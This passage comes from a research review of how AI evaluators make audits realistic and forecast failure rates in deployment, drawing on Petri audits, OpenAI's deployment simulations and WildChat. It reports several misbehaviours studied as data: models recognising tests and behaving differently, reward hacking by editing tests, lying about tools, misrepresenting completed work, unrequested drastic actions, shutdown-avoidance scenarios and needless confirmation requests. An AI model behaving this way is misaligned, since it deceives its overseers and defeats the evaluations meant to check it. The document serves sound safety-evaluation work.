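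Every generator did worse outside WildChat. Given descriptions of 45 prompts that one of the researchers had written to Claude Code, the generators produced less realistic prompts and followed the descriptions less closely. The fine-tuned DeepSeek model did best, though the error bars were large. WildChat contains messages to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is a poor guide to how people direct a coding agent.

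The researchers then let a Petri auditor call the many-shot Llama generator during audits for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They ran ten audits of up to 30 turns in each of five scenarios and compared them with 25 WildChat conversations in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. The realism win rate rose from 23% to 47% for the first user message alone but did not improve for entire audits.

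The judge's reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behavior in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%, but still often mentioned the harmful subject and how neatly the conversation unfolded. When it mistook a real conversation for the test, it often cited harmful content but rarely a neat storyline. The storyline therefore seems to be a real difference between audits and deployment, while suspicion of harmful content also affects genuine users.

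Most of the private generation methods described earlier also produce single prompts. The 47% result is encouraging for audits that grade one answer to one message. To find failures that appear only late in a conversation, the evaluator also has to simulate how a user reacts to the model's replies, and better opening messages do not help with that.

### Real system prompts, tools and codebases

In a coding audit, Petri's auditor normally has to invent the target's *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions), its tools and all the files it works on. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases that it could search, copy and adapt.

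They tested this on *reward hacking*, which here meant getting a test to pass by changing the test instead of fixing the code. In each of five scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 had to repair a bug, but one of the tests was impossible to pass, and the user had asked it not to modify the tests. Across 50 audits, the real materials raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Codebases less relevant to the task gave slightly lower scores. The judge flagged audits as too clean much less often, but it found slightly more inconsistencies in the tool results, probably because the auditor had more details to keep track of.

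Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, did it slightly more often in the more realistic audits, but with large error bars. These results don't rule out an effect of evaluation awareness on reward hacking. The judge still identified about two-thirds of the improved audits, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behavior only when it is nearly certain. The experiment was also small, with 50 audits in each group. At a hacking rate near 50%, the difference between groups would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

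Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses an approach that requires fewer resources. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten, and the researchers edited the seed instructions to add believable detail. On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced stated evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the edits alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. But several models also took drastic action on their own initiative less often. The new scenarios hid the opportunities for misbehavior among ordinary material, and some models overlooked them. An evaluator who saw only the lower score might mistake this for better behavior.

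### When the task gives the test away

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute separates two sources of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The suspicion can come from the *environment*, such as a tool that returns obviously fake results, or from the *task*, such as an unusual opportunity to sabotage safety research.

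To measure the first source alone, the team collected its own staff's Claude Code sessions and had a model summarize the task in each. The team then ran the same tasks in a simulated environment with a system prompt and tools modeled on Claude Code. Two of the three Claude models tested did worse than chance at telling the simulations from the real sessions, and the best, a preview version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When the team used the same environment for scenarios about sabotaging safety research, all the models identified the simulations more easily, and they often mentioned in their reasoning how sensitive the situation was.

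Kissane and colleagues saw the same problem in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. Even with real system prompts and tools available, the realism win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the scenario in more believable detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools raised it only to 19.3%.

Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task does not necessarily invalidate a test. If real users bring the same tasks in the same proportions, the model will be just as suspicious in deployment. In the formula above, the test needs the same s as deployment, and reducing s to zero would introduce an error. The argument is sound for tasks that already occur in the logs. It is harder to apply to high-stakes tasks that developers do not yet give to their models, because there are no real transcripts to compare for suspicion.

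The near-chance result for ordinary coding tasks may be out of date. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models. They started each audit with the first user message from one of 50 real Claude Code sessions, then asked the target to compare the result with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither of the team's two techniques for improving realism reached a win rate of 20% by itself. The two studies also simulated the environment differently, so the different results may not be due only to the newer models. Still, evaluators probably need to repeat realism checks for each new model.

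### Critique refinement and real coding scaffolds

The first of those techniques, *critique refinement*, uses the tested model to improve its own audit:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A copy of the target reads the conversation so far and explains what would make the draft look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy of the target picks the more realistic version, which becomes the new draft.

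In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts at every turn and refined each twice. Pairwise comparisons then eliminated all but one. The second technique, DISH, runs the target inside the software that developers use with it, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The target therefore receives the real system prompt and tool definitions, while the auditor still writes the user messages and tool results.

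The table shows the realism win rates against real chat and coding transcripts. The general set had 149 scenarios. The coding set had 24, half of which were rephrased versions of the other half.

| Target and judge | General set: Petri | General set: critique refinement | Coding set: Petri | Coding set: DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
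| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Combining both techniques gave the highest score for every target in the coding set, reaching 9% for GPT-5.5. But all these scores were far below 50%, and only the DISH gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. The results for spoken evaluation awareness were more favorable. It fell close to zero for several models after enough refinement, though those models could still identify the audits when asked. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat spoken awareness as a lower bound on how often a model detects a test, and identification on request as closer to an upper bound.

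Making an audit more realistic can also make it stray from its purpose. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge's rating of how well the audits followed their seed instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's feedback on drafts mentioned the test's specific aim in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Win rates still improved in scenarios where the audits stayed on topic, so most of the gain did not come from audits going off topic.

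The refined audits produced more concerning behavior in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but less in GPT-5.5. Evaluation awareness alone cannot explain this, because the refined scenarios were also longer and more gradual, with less obvious wrongdoing. Many of GPT-5.5's original failures were drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the refined audits rarely created the crises that led to them. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with a harmful request when it was part of routine work.

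An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between realism and the number of attempts. Ahlqvist and colleagues let the ordinary auditor go back and try several approaches, using about as much computing power as critique refinement. The worst behavior in these attempts was more concerning than what was found with critique refinement, but the transcripts were less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic attempts averaged a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement. More attempts are therefore the better choice for red-teaming current models. Realism matters more for estimating a rate, although these scenarios come from a library of tests, so their proportions provide no information about deployment.

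Letting the tested model help write its own test is also risky, because the model could, in principle, recommend changes that would let other copies of itself recognize the audit and pass it. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this in the models' reasoning, but did not investigate further.

### Starting from real conversations

An evaluator with access to real conversations can build most of an audit from them. In their deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues kept the opening part of real ChatGPT conversations and had a model write only the next response. They then asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from ordinary use or an evaluation. The copies classified 5.38% of real production conversations as evaluations, and 98.9% to 100% of each group of traditional tests. On this and two other measures of evaluation awareness, the simulated conversations were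 within a factor of 2.6 of production.

Some traditional tests, including competition mathematics and coding benchmarks, were very easy to recognize, and the detector often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. But without being asked, the model also commented on being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples across groups of traditional alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of production conversations.

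Replay is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may take a different path from the earlier model, and the evaluator then needs a believable result for a command that nobody ran. Williams and colleagues used a model to simulate these results for internal coding sessions at OpenAI. A judge saw the shared opening of a session followed by two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated. With no extra information, the simulator's version won 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave it:

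- the original session, so that identical commands could return identical results
- a copy of the codebase from the right date, in which it could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the win rate rose to 49.5%. This is the strongest realism result for coding agents so far, and it shows that better context can make simulated tool results convincing. However, the team included only sessions for which it had the complete state of the code. Most of the materials that helped would also be as restricted as the logs, so an outside auditor could not reproduce the result without the developer's help.

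Public coding sessions offer outsiders a partial substitute. LURE, a method by Ivanov and Africa (2026), replays a real session and adds one test request at the end. Ahlqvist and colleagues say its realism approaches that of genuine user conversations. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) let an auditor continue the session for up to three exchanges. A model picks a natural place to cut the session, the auditor steers the session toward a chosen situation, and a judge grades only what the target does after the cut. In one situation, the target is uploading code when its password fails, and a colleague's valid password is in a nearby file.

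These continuations had an average realism win rate of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.43 of the real sessions they came from. Petri audits built from scratch for the same situations scored 0.29. In five of the 900 continuations and one of the 100 unaltered sessions, the target raised the possibility that it was being tested.

The close match is partly a result of the method, because the judge compared whole transcripts and each continuation began with the same genuine text as its source session. Differences between the sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in scores. The tested model also receives the genuine opening, which makes the audit more realistic, but a single false detail afterwards can still reveal the test. Output from Kimi K3, one of the targets, described an invented file identifier as looking like a fake value. A stricter check would show the judge two endings for the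 same opening, as Williams and colleagues did. Lim and Neo's comparison also used only ten source sessions.

### Realistic prompts in the wrong proportions

A realism judge compares transcripts one pair at a time, so it cannot detect when a test set contains too many of one kind. Suppose an evaluator fills a test set with real prompts from the earlier three-type example, half ordinary and half emotional. Even a perfect judge would find nothing artificial, because every prompt is real, but the measured failure rate would be 255 per 100,000 instead of 78.5.

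Lim and Neo's results show that a realism score is a poor guide to the rate of unwanted behavior. The score was almost the same for all three situations, but the behavior occurred in 1% to 94% of the audits, depending mainly on the situation. They also chose their 100 sessions to cover many codebases, because about 30 would otherwise have come from a single one. That choice suits red-teaming better than estimating a rate.

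Selecting prompts by their realism score can make the mix less representative of real use, because judges also mistake harmful real conversations for tests. Suppose harmful requests make up 1% of real use, and the model fails on 3% of them and 0.01% of everything else. The true failure rate is about 40 per 100,000 requests. If a realism filter removes two-thirds of the harmful requests and nothing else, the measured rate falls to about 20, even though the remaining prompts look more realistic to the judge.

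An evaluator can reduce this problem by comparing each synthetic prompt, including harmful requests, only with real prompts of the same kind, and by rewriting prompts that look artificial instead of discarding them. The proportion of each kind of prompt then has to come from a separate source, such as a private histogram of the logs.

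## Forecasts checked against real deployment

Realistic prompts in plausible proportions can still give the wrong failure rate. The most direct test is to forecast a model's failure rates before release and compare them with the rates observed afterward. Williams and colleagues did this for three OpenAI releases using deployment simulation, the replay method described in the previous section. Their prompts came from real users and stayed inside the company, so the forecasts had no privacy noise or artificial wording. The accuracy of these forecasts is therefore a rough estimate of the best that synthetic prompts could currently achieve.

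### The procedure and the data

The simulation of a new model has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
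4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind and count the failures. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

The graders label only the new response, so the method doesn't capture how users would react to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues used about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They used GPT-5 only as a starting point and forecast the three later releases. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, 11 concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and 9 concern the model's own conduct, such as inventing tool results.

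The main error measure is the factor between the forecast f and the observed rate o, whichever is larger:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{f}{o}, \frac{o}{f}\right).$$

If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, forecasts of 10 and 40 are both off by a factor of 2. To avoid dividing by zero, the team estimated each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures among N responses.

They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first assumes that the new model will fail as often as the previous one did. The second, which covers only nine of the harmful-content categories, converts GPT-5.4's scores on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts into production rates. It uses a separate curve for each category, fitted to three earlier models.

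### Predicting the direction of change

For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Across the three releases and nine categories, 13 observed rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of these, and Challenging Prompts for seven. The simulation's one miss was disallowed sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would become less common. The observed rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

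Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores could not be used to predict a change in either direction, although the rate in production changed every time. Without these three cases, the simulation would be right in nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven out of ten. The ties are still a weakness of the test set, because prompts that no model fails can't be used to predict which model will do better in deployment. Similarly, GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, and the simulation predicted 12.0.

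For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted eight directions correctly and Challenging Prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance. These errors matter less for release decisions, but the advantage on large changes is hard to use because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot.

### Predicting the rates

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses.

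| Category | GPT-5.2 observed | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 observed | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
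| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast implied this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

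Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. It had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This pattern is partly built into the comparison, since assuming no change is bound to work well when rates change little.

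Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across all three releases. This high correlation mostly reflects large differences between categories that persist from one model to the next. For example, fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The typical errors are also close, with geometric means of about 1.75× and 1.8×.

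The formal comparison used a different score, which penalizes a forecast p according to how surprising it makes the observed share of failures θ:

$$L(p) = -\theta \ln p - (1-\theta)\ln(1-p).$$

A lower score is better, and common failures count much more toward it than rare ones. The 2.5× error on fabricated facts raises the score more than the 21× error on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts were about nine times as common. For an auditor who cares most about rare and severe failures, the separate category results are more useful than the average score.

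The replay can also find new failures. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated responses would have revealed it before release. However, this is a single case of a fairly common behavior, and the team ran the search retrospectively.

### Corrections after the outcomes were known

OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before releasing the model. It then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. The forecasts in the table were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, but not entirely before release.

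After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake in the code that turned Challenging Prompts scores into rates and a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows how the evidence changed. Each p-value is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

| Forecasts | p-value against previous rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
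|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is little reason to suspect that the team adjusted the analysis in its own favor. Williams and colleagues still say that the final advantage over Challenging Prompts should not count as confirmed, although its p-value is below the usual cutoff of 0.05. Only the March forecasts were made entirely in advance, and they did not clearly beat either alternative.

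### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these effects, the team also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Let r(X→Y) be the failure rate when model X answers prompts from model Y's deployment, and let r(X) be the observed rate for model X. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)} \cdot \frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

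The left side is the forecast divided by the outcome. The first factor on the right compares the same model's responses to old and new conversations in the same simulation, so it isolates the effect of changing the prompts. The second compares simulated and real responses to conversations from the same deployment, so it isolates the effect of the replay environment.

These two errors can partly cancel. If the environment halves the measured rate and the older prompts raise it by 50%, the forecast is only 25% too low. A good forecast therefore doesn't prove that both parts are accurate.

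The largest errors for GPT-5.4, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The team suspects the environment errors arose mainly because its software for generating responses differed from ChatGPT's, a problem it has since fixed. Producing realistic tool results is a more lasting difficulty, as the previous section described.

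Outside auditors could easily have larger errors of this kind, because they often access a model through an API that doesn't include the product's system prompt and search tool. Better audit prompts would not correct these errors.

The 2.5× figure is also not a general limit on the effect of changing use. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31 and the GPT-5.4 ones began on March 12, only about six weeks later. Both came from the same product, with the same exclusions. The error could well be larger if a company adds a major new tool or starts selling its chatbot to hospitals.

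Rates also varied during a single model's deployment. In the median category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although the largest changes occurred between models. OpenAI updated system prompts during these periods, so changes in how people used the models were not the only possible cause. Williams and colleagues had drawn their prompts from a long period of past use, but their later analysis suggested that using only the most recent conversations might have been better.

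### Later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to use the method but has not been able to check all of its forecasts. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and warned of significant biases. It forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses would violate the harassment policy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that changes to the simulation made it infeasible to validate the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. It also forecasts a harassment rate of only 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, but about as much disallowed content overall as for GPT-5.5. The lower harassment figure is therefore weak evidence that the newer model is less abusive. Forecasts from different versions of a simulation or grader may not be comparable, even when they use the same unit and category name.

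OpenAI compared the simulated rate for GPT-5.6 Sol with the simulated rate for GPT-5.5. Any bias that affects both models equally cancels, so the predicted relative change is more reliable than either rate. However, the bias can differ between models, for example if only one tries to use a tool that works badly in the simulation.

The environment itself seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behavior. Most of the errors for disallowed content were consistent with random variation, but several of those for misaligned behavior were too large to be explained that way.

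One forecast about coding agents has also been checked. OpenAI replayed coding sessions from its own staff and predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of the company's internal use then found an increase of similar size. In September 2026, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. These results concern OpenAI's employees, who may use coding agents quite differently from its customers.

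### WildChat as a public stand-in

Outsiders cannot run these replays on private logs, but they can use WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. The version OpenAI used in its experiments contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response. They compared the failure rates with those observed in ChatGPT. The mean error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in a category 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

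The forecasts are more accurate than one might expect from conversations that are two to three years old. They can separate failures that happen a few times per 100,000 responses from those that happen hundreds of times. They are less useful for choosing between two similar models, since more than a third of the pairwise predictions were wrong.

Individual errors can also be much larger than the mean. In their companion analysis, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. An estimate of 30 per 100,000 would therefore be compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 330 per 100,000.

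Prompts from WildChat elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the one in deployment, even though the original WildChat conversations could not have contained this failure. Old prompts can therefore expose a new model's failures, as long as ordinary questions trigger them.

Published rates from the previous model could be an even better basis for a forecast than WildChat. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates to forecast GPT-5.4's gave a typical error of about 1.8×, compared with 2.44× for WildChat, but the WildChat figure covers three models, so the averages may not be strictly comparable. Old rates also cannot cover a new kind of failure, and outsiders would have to trust the developer's figures.

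Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response contained anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from the auditing tool Petri, the two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. This is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios with much higher stakes. The researchers do not know whether WildChat captures a general tendency toward safe behavior or Petri's overall scores depend heavily on ordinary faults, such as giving in too easily to users. GPT-5.4 may also favor other OpenAI models as a judge, though replacing it with o3, an older OpenAI model, hardly changed the ranking. The researchers had no production rates for the other companies' models, so the comparison does not show how well WildChat predicts those models' failures in deployment.

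### Why the paper and the companion post differ

The two publications describe the same project but report different errors for WildChat.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Categories | 20 | 19 |
| Mean error for misaligned behavior | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| The same, when the grader cannot see the model's reasoning | 3.1× | 4.0× |

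Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the two additional models. The lists of categories also differ slightly. The post includes biological risk but leaves out both sexual content involving minors and remarks about being tested. The paper's 2.44× is an average over all categories, while the post's 3.6× covers only misaligned behavior, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The publications also differ in how much worse WildChat appears than private data. WildChat's mean error is about 1.4 times as large in the paper, while the post gives a ratio of 1.86. The post compared WildChat with replays of conversations from each model's own deployment, which a developer doesn't have before release, so the paper's comparison is closer to a real forecast.

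The last row of the table matters to outsiders because companies rarely let them read a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader increased the mean error in both analyses, though the difference in the paper was not statistically significant. The effect depends on the category. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A confident answer looks much the same whether or not the model's reasoning expressed doubt. Fabricated facts raise a similar problem, because OpenAI's definition requires the model's reasoning to show that it knew the information was false.

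The post connects six categories with agentic use: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. It says that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This figure cannot be on the same scale as the 3.6× average, which covers these six categories and only two others. Even if the forecasts for those two were perfect, an error of 37× in these six would give an average of about 28×. The post calls the 37× a "raw" error without explaining the calculation. A few cases with almost no failures in one of the two datasets could produce such a number, so it is better read as a sign that some agentic forecasts were very poor than as a typical error.

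Forecasts for the agentic categories were also significantly worse on a second measure, which is based on the same kind of score as the formal tests. All of these results come from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in a coding product. Nobody has shown that WildChat can be used to predict failure rates for coding agents.

### How WildChat differs from current use

WildChat's errors come partly from its age and partly from its users, who were unusual even when it was new. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a larger release, WildChat-4.8M, with conversations that about 12,000 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. The table shows how often some subjects came up among people who used each service on ten days or fewer.

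| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |

Overall, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Hicke and Tomlinson think this is probably because WildChat was hosted on Hugging Face, which is mainly a platform for AI developers. Copilot is also an imperfect standard, since it belongs to a search engine and many people used it to look up facts.

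The creative writing is also very repetitive. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations in WildChat and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including fan fiction and erotica. Heavy users produced much of it, including one who asked for versions of the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations. An auditor who treats such repeated requests as independent samples will overestimate the precision of the result. The repeated requests may also affect some categories much more than others, since a request for erotica tests a model's rules on sexual content but reveals little about whether it lies about tools.

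Other WildChat conversations come from software rather than from people typing. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M are *templated*, meaning that each belongs to a group of at least 100 that begin with the same 500 characters. This figure does not apply to OpenAI's experiments, because the set OpenAI used ends in May 2024 and nine of the ten most common templates appeared mainly in bursts after September 2024. The tenth, a request to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, may also have affected the earlier set.

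The mix of uses also changed quickly. Between April and September 2024, the share of Copilot conversations in which people looked up simple facts fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the change came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones, while individual users changed their habits very little. A chat log can therefore become outdated even if the people in it keep the same habits.

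The shift toward agentic use is harder to measure with these datasets because WildChat contains almost no agentic use. About 67% of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. In longer conversations, the earlier replies came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the tested model must continue from an older model's answers. A current assistant might instead be continuing from twenty minutes of its own web searches and spreadsheet edits.

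LMSYS-Chat-1M, the other large public collection, is probably a worse substitute. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), people used the service behind it mainly to evaluate models, and its conversations are shorter and contain more odd or poorly defined tasks. *RAW* (2026) notes that it also lacks timestamps and user identifiers, whereas WildChat has timestamps and scrambled IP addresses. An auditor using LMSYS-Chat-1M therefore cannot select the most recent conversations or check whether one person wrote hundreds of them.

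### Reweighting public conversations

Reweighting WildChat to match current use would be an obvious remedy, but no one seems to have published an attempt to do this and compare the resulting failure rates with those in deployment. OpenAI's experiments used a plain random sample.

The closest example is *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how well models explain their own behavior. Its dataset includes at most five prompts from any group that begins with the same 100 characters, and it adds conversations with tools or system prompts from three other public collections. The final mix is 91.3% WildChat. These changes make the data more varied, but they don't match it to any measured population. The limit of five prompts per group could distort a failure rate, as could the removal of duplicates in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

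Weighting by subject would be simple if a developer published each subject's current share, perhaps as a private histogram. Using the figures from Hicke and Tomlinson, making the occasional WildChat users match the occasional Copilot users would give each creative-writing conversation a weight of about 0.16 and each travel conversation about 5.3. If we treat the published shares for all 30 subjects as shares of conversations, weighting would reduce the effective sample size to about 56% of the actual number, which is an acceptable loss.

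We cannot tell from this how much the forecasts would improve. Matching subjects would help if WildChat's errors came mainly from too much fiction and too little travel advice, but not if people now ask about the same subjects in longer conversations, with uploaded files and web searches. Reweighting cannot add tool calls that WildChat doesn't contain, and this missing material probably matters most for the categories in which its forecasts were worst. Part of the 2.44× error may also come from the replay environment, which reweighting doesn't change.

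OpenAI could test this without releasing any conversations. It already has grades for WildChat responses and the corresponding production rates for several models. It could group the WildChat and production conversations by subject, length and tool use, reweight the WildChat results to match production, and report the error in each category before and after reweighting. If weights based on one model's deployment also improved the forecasts for the next model, outsiders would have good reason to use them.

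## Estimating failures too rare to sample directly

Many of the failure rates that OpenAI forecast and later checked were between a few and a few hundred per 100,000 responses, but some failures would matter at much lower rates. If people send a chatbot a billion prompts a day, a one-in-ten-million failure happens about 100 times a day, but a test of 100,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it.

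### The lowest rate a sample can detect

If the failure rate is r, a sample of n prompts from the deployment distribution contains at least one failure with probability

$$1-(1-r)^n \approx 1-e^{-rn}.$$

The chance of seeing at least one failure in n prompts reaches 95% when the failure rate r is about 3/n. For 100,000 prompts, that rate is about 0.003%. A million conversations have about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million, and Williams and colleagues describe such a failure as unlikely to appear in a simulation of that size. Raising the chance to 95% would take 30 million conversations.

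Estimating a failure rate takes far more data than observing one failure. The relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so getting it down to 10% requires about 100 failures. That takes about 333,000 prompts if the failure rate is 30 per 100,000, and about a billion if it is one in ten million.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They had about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, in which a failure at that rate would occur about 20 times. The 3/n rule, which requires only that a failure be likely to occur at least once, would have allowed a threshold of about 0.0004%. The higher threshold makes sense because an automated search for unknown behavior can miss individual cases. If the search had a 10% chance of detecting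 each case, it would have an 88% chance of detecting at least one of 20. It found no new kind of misbehavior in the GPT-5.4 conversations, but rarer kinds may exist.

### Rare responses and rare prompts

A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts overall might fail at that rate on every prompt, or it might fail every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. In the first case, an evaluator can find the failure by sampling enough responses to any prompt. In the second, sampling more responses to the same prompt won't reveal the failure unless that prompt is one of the few that trigger it.

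Some methods estimate how often a model fails on a fixed prompt x, which is the probability h(x) from the definition of the failure rate. Others estimate how often failing prompts occur in a population. To get a deployment rate, the evaluator has to average h(x) over the deployment distribution P, which they can't observe when the logs are restricted. Even very precise estimates of h(x) for every prompt in a test set therefore don't give the deployment rate.

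### Sampling more where failures occur

Auditors can estimate the rate of rare failures by drawing prompts or responses from a proposal distribution that favors failures, then using importance weights to correct for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest extending deployment simulation in this way, but warn that the extension would not be enough if a new capability creates failures that old conversations do not trigger.

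For a model that always gives the same response to a prompt, the ideal proposal would draw each prompt with probability P(x)h(x)/r_P. It would produce only failing prompts, in their natural proportions, and each would have a weight of exactly r_P, so one draw would give the failure rate. Practical methods try to approximate this proposal because building it requires knowing every failure and the failure rate in advance.

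Even a crude approximation can help. In the earlier example with ordinary, emotional and rare tool-use prompts, suppose the generator writes equal numbers of each. The model fails on about 6,800 of 100,000 generated prompts, compared with about 79 of 100,000 real ones. The generated set is far more useful to a red team, but its raw failure rate is 87 times too high. With the correct weights, the estimate averages the true rate of 78.5 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 6, compared with about 9 for the same number of real prompts.

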